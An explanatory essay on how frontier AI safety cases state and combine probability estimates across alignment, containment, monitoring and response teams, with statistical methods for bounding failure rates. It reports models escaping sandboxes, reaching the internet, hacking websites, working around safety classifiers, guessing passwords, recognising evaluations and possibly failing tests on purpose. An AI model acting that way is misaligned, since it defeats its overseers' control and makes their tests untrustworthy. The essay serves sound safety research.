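# Probability estimates in AI safety cases: how many teams produce them and who answers for them

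## What a safety case is, and which teams build a frontier AI system

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, researchers and a few AI companies have tried to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These cases often contain or imply a probability that the system will do serious harm over some period. Nobody can know that probability alone for a frontier model, because one group trains the model, another builds the sandbox it runs in, and others monitor what it does. Someone has to combine what these groups believe about their own parts into an overall figure, and someone has to answer for it.

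The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree. The top claim is what the whole case has to establish. It is supported by sub-claims that, if all true, make it true. The branches end in leaf claims, which are narrow enough for a test result or an audit to support directly. The argument holds only in a stated context, meaning a particular version of the system, group of users and period of time.

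Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide the same material into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective has to be an outcome, so "we followed the standard" and "we ran the best tests available" do not qualify. The system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades the reader otherwise. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model of that time, with the objective of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free account, with an allowance for a year of improvement through better prompting and tooling, after which the developer has to write a new case. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do the damage. The evidence includes evaluation results, a consultation of experts on where to set the danger thresholds, and a report from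 an outside red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). It is hard to see how that evidence could support a figure as low as one in ten million, but they offer the sketch to show the form of a safety case and do not claim that it would.

Authors usually draw the tree. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) names two common notations, Claims Arguments Evidence and goal structuring notation. In the second, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, and the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller goals is a "strategy" in a parallelogram. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) supplies the material for a small example. The top goal is that the AI systems will not cause a catastrophe, and the strategy below it is to take each unacceptable outcome in turn. One goal under that strategy is "All AI system weights will remain on lab servers". (The weights are the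 numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.) This goal splits into two more, that outsiders will not steal the weights without help from the AI systems and that the AI systems will not smuggle the weights out themselves. The goal about outsiders is a leaf claim, and the evidence beneath it could be a report by independent auditors who tried to break into the company.

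Authors are tempted to skip the strategies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the 2024 template skips them. It attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and offshore oil, rail and defence followed. Before safety cases, showing that a plant was safe had mostly meant showing that it obeyed the design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a company could obey every rule without ever examining the safety of the whole system. The safety case made the developer responsible for explaining why the system was safe.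 Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do, and critics have long complained that they give false assurance.

The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March, and Buhl and colleagues followed in October. That year the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, opened a research programme on safety cases. Two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already written some version of the idea into their safety policies. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, so it set out to produce "sketches", detailed arguments that rest on guesses about future experiments. Anthropic also wrote sketches, for an imagined model whose developers could no longer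 rule out that it could cause a catastrophe.

AI systems fit the older practice badly in some respects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists continuous change, behaviour that varies with context, and capabilities that emerge unplanned. Even so, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, counts safety cases among the company's new processes. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI guidelines quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* had described safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

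### The six steps

In the framework of Clymer and colleagues, the developer first describes what it wants to do. The system under study, called the "macrosystem", consists of all the models, other software and people that operate together. The framework's example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, along with the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting access. The developer also states the decision, such as giving a thousand beta testers access through a chat window, and the period it covers.

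In step two, the developer replaces "no catastrophe" with a list of concrete unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. In step three, the developer justifies the argument's assumptions about the setting, for instance that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will respect the terms of service. In step four, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to study, typically a single AI agent plus the classifier that screens its outputs.

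Step five asks how likely it is that some subsystem, acting alone, brings about an unacceptable outcome. The arguments available fall into four families:

- **Inability:** the AI could not do it anywhere.
- **Control:** it could not do it past the safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it will not.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser with a record of sound judgement vouches for it.

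Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve, since inability is the easiest to show and the first to stop being true.

For step five, Clymer and colleagues argue that a developer that catches one bad attempt will change how it treats every similar system. They therefore reject the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one disaster if each of *n* subsystems has the same independent chance *p* of causing one. They work through an extreme policy in which the developer shuts everything down as soon as anyone catches a clear and competent attempt, and restarts only when the safety case is approved again. Under this policy, the risk is the chance that any competent attempt occurs, multiplied by the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches one.

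The second factor is the probability that the AI succeeds before the developer catches it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the developer catches it with probability *c*, and otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI can try again. Summing the probabilities of success on the first try, the second, and so on gives *s* / (*s* + *c*). If *s* is 1% and *c* is 9%, the result is 10%, ten times the probability for a single attempt. This formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they are not, because an AI system that fails unnoticed has learned something about the controls. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model a generous number of practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

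In step six, the developer looks for problems that arise only when subsystems interact. Many agents might attack at once, before anyone can react, or pool knowledge that none of them has alone. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to drop its rules, might spread from one agent to the next. This is the weakest part of the framework in practice, because tests that work on one agent and its monitor become unmanageable for a thousand agents, and Clymer and colleagues offer mostly indirect measures, such as checking how research quality grows as more copies work together.

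At the end the developer may, if it wishes, write a probability on each claim in the tree and combine them. For two claims that must both hold, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

and where either one is enough,

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A given not B)] × [1 − P(B)].

Clymer and colleagues call this optional, which seems at odds with their own definition of a safety case. That definition requires the estimated chance of catastrophe to be below a threshold such as 0.1%, so someone has to produce an estimate. It is hard to get one from separate teams because each of the rules contains a "given", and a team that knows only about A cannot say how A behaves once B has failed.

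Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection, that the framework concentrates on the decision to deploy and so tends to justify a finished system by the absence of bad test results. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed up. Clymer and colleagues mention that their steps could also be used to decide whether to continue training, but they don't develop the idea. The training stage has since become urgent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a "Critical" level of capability that requires safeguards during development as well as at release, and in August 2026 the company announced that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level for cybersecurity.

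### The groups behind a model

A safety case for a training run needs contributions from people who may never have worked together. Their job titles vary by company, but the work divides roughly as follows.

| Group | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | The base model, and knowledge of what went into it |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | The tasks a model practises on, and the graders that score it |
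| Post-training | The behaviour of the finished model: what it refuses, how honest it is about its actions |
| Evaluation | Measurements of capability and behaviour |
| Security | Sandboxes, network barriers, protection of the weights |
| Monitoring | Detectors that watch the model at work, and the alerts they raise |
| Product | Decisions on who gets access, and to which tools |
| Outside contractors | Review of flagged outputs, red-teaming, independent assessment |

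Companies have tried different ways of gathering all this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave one Preparedness team the job of collecting material from Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research and turning it into regular reports. By April 2025 several teams shared the work, a spokesperson told Obsolete for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). Apollo is sending six people for four months, with access to training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring systems, according to announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

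The parts of a frontier AI system seem to last for very different lengths of time, though public evidence is thin and comes mostly from one company. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI kept the base model, which it hoped to train further with reinforcement learning and use for later GPT-6 models, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. So the last layer of training can be scrapped less than a month after the previous release, while any flaws in the base model pass into several products.

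Security and monitoring last even longer, because many models share them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the same monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. If the people who run this monitoring are too optimistic about it, they are too optimistic about every training run it covers. The people in charge can also change quickly. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's Preparedness team lost two heads in the nine months to April 2025.

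### A training run and its four teams

Take a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model can write and execute code. The top claim is that during the run it will do no serious harm to anybody's systems outside the training environment. Four teams protect the run, and each has its own way of failing:

- The **alignment team** trains the model not to attempt unauthorised actions. Its part fails if the model makes a serious attempt anyway.
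- The **containment team** builds the sandbox and the network barriers. Its part fails if an attempt gets out.
- The **monitoring team** runs the detectors. Its part fails if no alert goes out while there is still time to act.
- The **response team** investigates alerts and can stop the run. Its part fails if it has the alert and still does not stop the model before the harm is done.

Harm occurs only if the model makes an attempt, the attempt escapes, and either no alert comes or the response comes too late. Monitoring and response therefore form a single barrier, which fails if either one fails. Each of the four teams can give a component estimate, the probability it assigns to its own part failing in the stated way under stated conditions. The system estimate, the probability of the harm itself, has to be derived from those four estimates and the links between them, and none of the teams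 owns it.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the alignment team makes a trustworthiness argument and the other three make a control argument. Teams making a control argument assume that the model is already trying its best to cause harm, so the containment team's estimate is conditional on the alignment team having failed.

The arrangement follows OpenAI's fairly closely. OpenAI names alignment, security and monitoring as its three safeguards, and divides the response to alerts among safety, security and research staff. For the most serious kind of alert, these staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring.

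On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration mistake in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. Alignment and containment had both failed, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

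OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on the records of a worse case from July, when its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reported that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but the test used the incident that the system's builders had most in mind.

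Each team also makes assumptions about the other teams' work, and these interface assumptions are easy to leave out of an estimate. The monitoring team assumes that the model's written reasoning is still informative after the alignment team's training. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat. The response team assumes that a stop command works. OpenAI built its stop mechanism, the Control Room, into the infrastructure that runs all its models, and IT之家 reports that it cuts off further output within 35 seconds of the order.

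## What the probability in a safety case states

Suppose the four teams behind the training run agree that the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 and report this to the company's management. Management cannot do much with the figure until the teams say what counts as harm, how much damage they have in mind, whether the figure covers one run or a year of runs, which safeguards they assume, and what risk the company would face anyway. Without these details, two managers could both accept the figure and picture risks that differ by a factor of hundreds.

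### Event, severity, exposure and baseline

The probability in a safety case can change completely depending on which event counts as harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document published with the model to describe its tests and risks, lists misbehaviour that the company's monitoring caught while staff used the model. Opus 5 sometimes tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. An early version that had lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions or into services in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). This figure directly measures how often the model broke rules, at least in the cases that monitoring caught. It is nearly useless for estimating the probability of a disaster, because Anthropic judged that the attempts were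 aimed at finishing the user's task.

A safety case needs to state severity separately because the size of some events is hard to judge. Anthropic is most worried about a model taking an action that would "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The probability of this event is the probability that another probability rises, so a reader needs to know how large a rise counts as substantial. Developers can also combine severity and probability in a single risk figure. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined misalignment risk as expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size. By that measure, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths are equal risks, with ten expected deaths each, although a government might well tolerate only one of them.

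Exposure is the number of chances the event has to happen. If the runs are independent, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ turns a risk per run into a risk over *n* runs. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 4.9% over 500 runs and 39% over 5,000. The formula can also turn a total risk into a risk per run. A company that will accept a 0.1% risk over a year of 500 runs can allow each run a risk of only about 2 in a million. Clymer and colleagues object to the formula because developers react to the first attempt they catch. This is a good reason to adjust the result, but a team that reports a risk per run without the number of runs still omits most of the information.

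In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi counts 141,006 occasions on which an evaluation unintentionally gave a model internet access. On three of them, the model hacked real websites. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a trial of 500 occasions would have had only about a 1% chance of turning up a single case. Anthropic did not notice the problem until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

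The conditions attached to a probability matter as much as exposure. Suppose the containment team estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape if the model makes a serious attempt, and the model makes one in 1 out of 100 runs. The probability of an escape in an ordinary run is then 1 in a million, and over 500 runs it is 0.05%. A manager who mistakes the conditional figure for the unconditional one overstates the risk a hundredfold. The opposite mistake is also easy to make, and it is more dangerous because it understates the risk.

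The baseline is what the company compares the risk with. Anthropic describes the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview", so its baseline is its own earlier models. A company can also take other companies' existing models as the baseline and estimate how much risk its own model adds. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report considers this marginal risk as well as the absolute risk. Both are worth knowing, but the marginal figure can mislead when every company uses it. If ten companies sell models and any one would be enough for an attacker, each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk.

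The teams' figure would need more detail to be usable. They could say, for example, that over the 500 runs planned for next year, with the current sandbox and monitoring, the probability that the model does more than $10 million of damage to outside systems is at most 5%, compared with zero if the runs do not go ahead. Management may well find 5% unacceptable, although 1 in 10,000 sounded fine.

### Frequency, belief and confidence

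Even a complete statement leaves open whether its probability is a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is a count of events divided by a count of chances. The rate of rule-breaking in Opus 5's completions is a frequency, and anyone with the logs could recount it. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, which can be an event that has never happened. In a safety case, confidence is the degree of belief that a particular claim is true. The containment team might claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to escape the sandbox succeed, and be 90% confident in that claim. The 90% describes the team's knowledge of the sandbox, not its escape rate, and the system estimate has to allow for the 10% chance that the claim is false.

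Treating uncertainty about one fact that all runs share as a frequency for each run produces wrong arithmetic. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their sandbox has no flaw, and give a 1% chance to a flaw that would let the model out in one run out of 100. Their probability of an escape on the next run is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Over 500 runs, their probability of at least one escape is about 1%, because an escape is almost certain if the flaw exists and impossible if it doesn't. If 1 in 10,000 were a frequency that applied independently to every run, the probability would be 4.9%. The engineers are therefore less likely to see any escape than that frequency would imply, but if they see one, they should expect several.

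### Christiano's forecast

A public forecast from November 2026 is a good test of these distinctions. Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (a training method central to ChatGPT), gave three lectures on the danger of an AI takeover. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI, but he was speaking only for himself. He said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. One could fairly ask how OpenAI could approve any safety case while a member of that committee believes this.

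Christiano's event is a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who objected would have as much hope as one individual against the US military. The exposure covers every AI system that anyone builds over three years, including many that do not exist yet, and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year. His coin-flip estimate assumes that developers take the fastest and easiest route. He hopes they won't and that the real probability is much lower, but he still calls the risk under realistic policies "exceptionally high". The number is a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Christiano says he has no quantitative model or set of comparable cases, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

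A safety case for one model covers only that model, for a stated period, with its safeguards running. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models in three years, each with a sound case that its chance of causing a takeover is below 0.1%, the example threshold in Clymer and colleagues' definition. The probability that at least one of the 50 causes a takeover is then below 5%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the failures are strongly dependent. For the overall probability of a takeover to reach 50%, nearly all the risk would have to come from models without a case or with a faulty one. There would presumably be many such models if everyone took the easiest route, as in Christiano's condition.

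Christiano's forecast is compatible with a sound safety case for one model. But someone who thinks a takeover is highly probable cannot consistently expect every dangerous model of the next three years to have a sound case at 0.1%. A person who shares Christiano's view should therefore examine each new case more closely, especially one for a model more capable than any before it.

The forecast also changed slightly when Rob Wiblin introduced the lectures for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. He described the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, which assumes that existing precautions stay in place. Christiano's condition was that the world builds AI in the easiest way, which may mean dropping some of them. A condition can change in the same way when a containment team's estimate reaches a board of directors several years later.

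### What developers publish

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should support a clear conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying the system. In the sketches that followed, Anthropic left the bound blank because the right threshold depended on information it did not yet have. It also gave no probabilities for the steps of the arguments, because the results of research could justify very different degrees of confidence. The imaginary developer in the sketches instead has to show that the overall risk from sabotage is "very low" and that its monitoring catches worrying reasoning "with high probability".

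Anthropic still stated risk in words when it moved on to real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same grade. That month it also rated the risk from automated research "very low", a conclusion that METR (2026) found inadequately supported. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, Anthropic settled on "very low, but higher than for previous models". The grade was still "very low", so Anthropic had to add a clause to report that the risk had risen. Outsiders can't tell whether "higher" meant a tenth more or ten times more.

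Opus 5 received the same grade on 24 July 2026. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, repeats the new grade. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light, not to worse behaviour in the September models. The August report that introduced the grade covered events only up to 15 July, before Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 came out. The measured rate of models working around their restrictions did not visibly change either. Anthropic puts it below 0.01% of monitored completions for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

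Anthropic's risk grade in the August report, as thezvi relays it, reflects both how likely harm is and how far Anthropic trusts its own argument. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from its monitoring, and that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It concludes that these claims support a grade of "very low", then assesses the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty". The change is defensible, since doubt about a safety argument should raise a careful reader's estimate of the probability of harm, and thezvi would have chosen "low" for the same reason. But a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell whether Anthropic found a new danger or became less confident in an existing argument for safety, and these call for different work.

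Neither the July card's "very low" nor the September summary's "low" comes with a probability. Anthropic's general policy seems unlikely to supply one either. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the February 2026 version of the policy replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong argument for safety. He objects that Anthropic itself decides which arguments are strong.

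The frameworks of the other two leading developers are more specific about severity than about probability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sorts models by capability and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of such harm, but sets no probability threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets capability levels that trigger a review and calls for the remaining risk to be acceptable, without quantifying "acceptable". The explicit limits in this field, such as Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% and the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, are non-binding examples from researchers illustrating what a safety case might look like.

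### Numbers or words

One serious argument for using words instead of numbers is that a figure such as 1 in 10,000 looks like a measurement. By the time it reaches a board of directors, nobody may remember that it began as a guess by four engineers. Christiano is reluctant to put a number on takeover because of the same worry. A numerical limit also gives teams an incentive to cheat. If the limit is 0.1% and the first estimate is 0.13%, the team can keep revising its assumptions until it gets 0.09%.

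A fairly simple way to avoid false precision is to give a range and say where it came from. "Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, on the judgement of four engineers, with no test data" makes clear how little the team knows, and is far more useful than "low". A team under pressure can talk itself from "moderate" down to "low" as easily as it can lower a number, but the change in wording leaves less of a trail. If an estimate moves from 0.13% to 0.09%, a reviewer can ask which assumption changed.

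The problem with verbal estimates is clearest when several teams have to combine their work. Suppose all four teams on the training run tell management that the probability of their own part failing is "low", given that the earlier barriers have already failed. Management can't tell from these reports whether "low" means 10% or 1%. If it means 10% to all of them, an attempt occurs with probability 10%, escapes with probability 10%, and gets past monitoring and response with probability 19%, for a total probability of 0.19%. If it means 1%, the total is about 0.0002%, almost a thousand times smaller.

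Risks graded in words are also hard to add. Anthropic's August report grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so, as thezvi points out, the overall risk could not have been below "low" whatever the other claims established. Words are enough for that conclusion, because a total is never smaller than any of its parts, but nobody can work out from them how many "low" risks make a "moderate" one.

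Numbers are also easier to prove wrong. If the monitoring team claims to miss 5% of attempts, a red team can stage 200 attempts and expect about ten to get through. If 40 get through, the claim is probably wrong, whereas the team might still be able to defend a claim to miss "few" attempts. This advantage is much weaker for the top claim than for leaf claims, because nobody can run enough trials to check a one-in-ten-million probability of catastrophe.

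People who agree on a word can mean very different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA, who had worked on the estimate, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and that an official who read it had thought the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

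Publishing a scale that defines the words does not fully solve this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. The psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the scale in 2009 by asking volunteers what probabilities the panel's sentences conveyed. Even volunteers who could consult the scale tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they read "very unlikely" as too high a probability. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

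A developer could do the same and publish "very low (below 1 in 10,000 per year)", if it has a figure it is willing to defend. A published figure would also have made a mistake in June 2026 easier to settle. The summary in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", but the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Readers could have checked a number, even a mistyped one, against the estimates behind it.

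## How a team arrives at an estimate for its component

The containment team can start by attacking a copy of its own sandbox. A red team, or a model instructed to break out, makes a serious attempt to reach the internet, and the team repeats this as many times as it can. If some attempts succeed, the team can report a failure rate. More often, it fixes each hole it finds and continues until no attempt succeeds. The observed rate is then zero, but the team shouldn't conclude that the true rate is zero.

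### Clean trials and the rule of three

Suppose each attempt escapes with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team wants the largest *p* that it cannot yet rule out, and by convention it rules out any value that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. At the boundary,

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

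*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a team sees no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a containment team that has run 60 trials without an escape, the bound is 3/60, or 0.05, so the results are still compatible with a sandbox that lets out one serious attempt in 20. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 trials without an escape.

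When a component has had no failures in *n* trials, statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were above this bound, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound alone does not justify 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that confidence also depends on what the team believed before the trials. It would be roughly 95% for a team that began by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

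An upper bound on the probability of failure is too high to serve as a best guess. If a team treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing, its best guess after *n* trials without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2), a formula Laplace proposed in the 18th century. For 60 trials, that gives about 1.6%. Whoever combines the four teams' figures needs to know whether each one is an upper bound or a best guess, since the bound in this example is about three times the guess.

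A single escape raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 47,000 trials to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the team fixes the hole, the sandbox has changed, so strictly speaking the trial count restarts from zero.

A team can still test for a probability as low as 1 in 10,000. If a staged attempt takes an hour and the team has 100 machines, it can run 30,000 attempts in under two weeks. But 30,000 attempts by an AI model rarely provide as much evidence as 30,000 independent trials.

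### Why trials on AI models count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials. A red team is likely to reach 30,000 attempts by trying 300 variations of each of perhaps 100 techniques, and if one variation fails, the next will probably fail for the same reason. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between trials in the same group. With *m* = 300 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 attempts are equivalent to about 970 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.3%. If all variations of a technique succeed or fail together, the attempts are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3%.

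The trials also have to resemble the real runs. Trials on a correctly configured copy of a sandbox cannot reveal a configuration mistake in the original, like the DNS error that let OpenAI's model onto the internet in September 2026. Much smaller differences can also change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by AISI in which scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

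Unlike a valve or a flight computer, an AI model can also recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also scored well above chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability of more than 83% that they were looking at a test.

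Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what models do, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises results on both sides. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being tested, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Both results could be right, since a model has reason to hide covert actions but not most answers. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, in which case editing the text would miss the effect.

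*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

If a model can recognise tests, the team's estimate can be much too low. Suppose the alignment team runs 3,000 trials without seeing an unauthorised action, but the model recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 300 trials show how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on the rate of unauthorised actions is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises all of them, the team has learned nothing about real use. Training can make this problem worse while appearing to help. As *The Evaluation Differential* reports, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but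 also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

The containment team can make its estimate more easily, because it can have people or a model attack the containment, and the test works even if the model can tell it is being tested. When a model is the attacker, though, the result is reliable only if the model tries its hardest, and it might fail on purpose so that it could escape later.

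### The limit of testing

When the required probability of failure is very low, even perfect trials would take too long to show that a system meets it. In the classic argument, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software. They assumed that the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for one failure is more than a million years when testing a single copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies side by side.

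Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs, then extends the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. This assumes the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. They also rejected the idea of running several separately written programs and taking the majority output, because the calculation of the combined failure rate depends on the programs failing independently.

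Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a long record without failures justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system work for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will work for another 1,000. In general, after a period *t* without failures, the chance of getting through a further period *s* is *t*/(*t* + *s*). To be 99.9% sure of one more safe year, this observer would first need to see 999 safe years. Greater confidence is reasonable only if the observer had good grounds for it before testing began, for instance from the design.

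Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. The people who write engineering standards seem to agree. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

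Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. They thought this irrelevant to flight control, which needs at least ten inputs a second. A sandbox is closer to this exception. If a model makes a serious attempt to escape in one run out of 100, a company with 500 runs a year faces about five attempts a year, while the containment team can stage thousands in a week.

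In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the top claim limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in ten million per year. To support that limit through trials of the whole system, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe. A safety case with a limit like that has to rest mostly on other evidence. It can rest on the design, on tests of the parts, or on the judgment of knowledgeable people, and somebody has to turn each of these into a probability.

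### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a procedure for getting probability estimates from experts with as little distortion as possible. The nuclear industry has used it for decades. One common version is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* to estimate how much AI models help cybercriminals. The containment team could use the same protocol to arrive at an estimate for its component.

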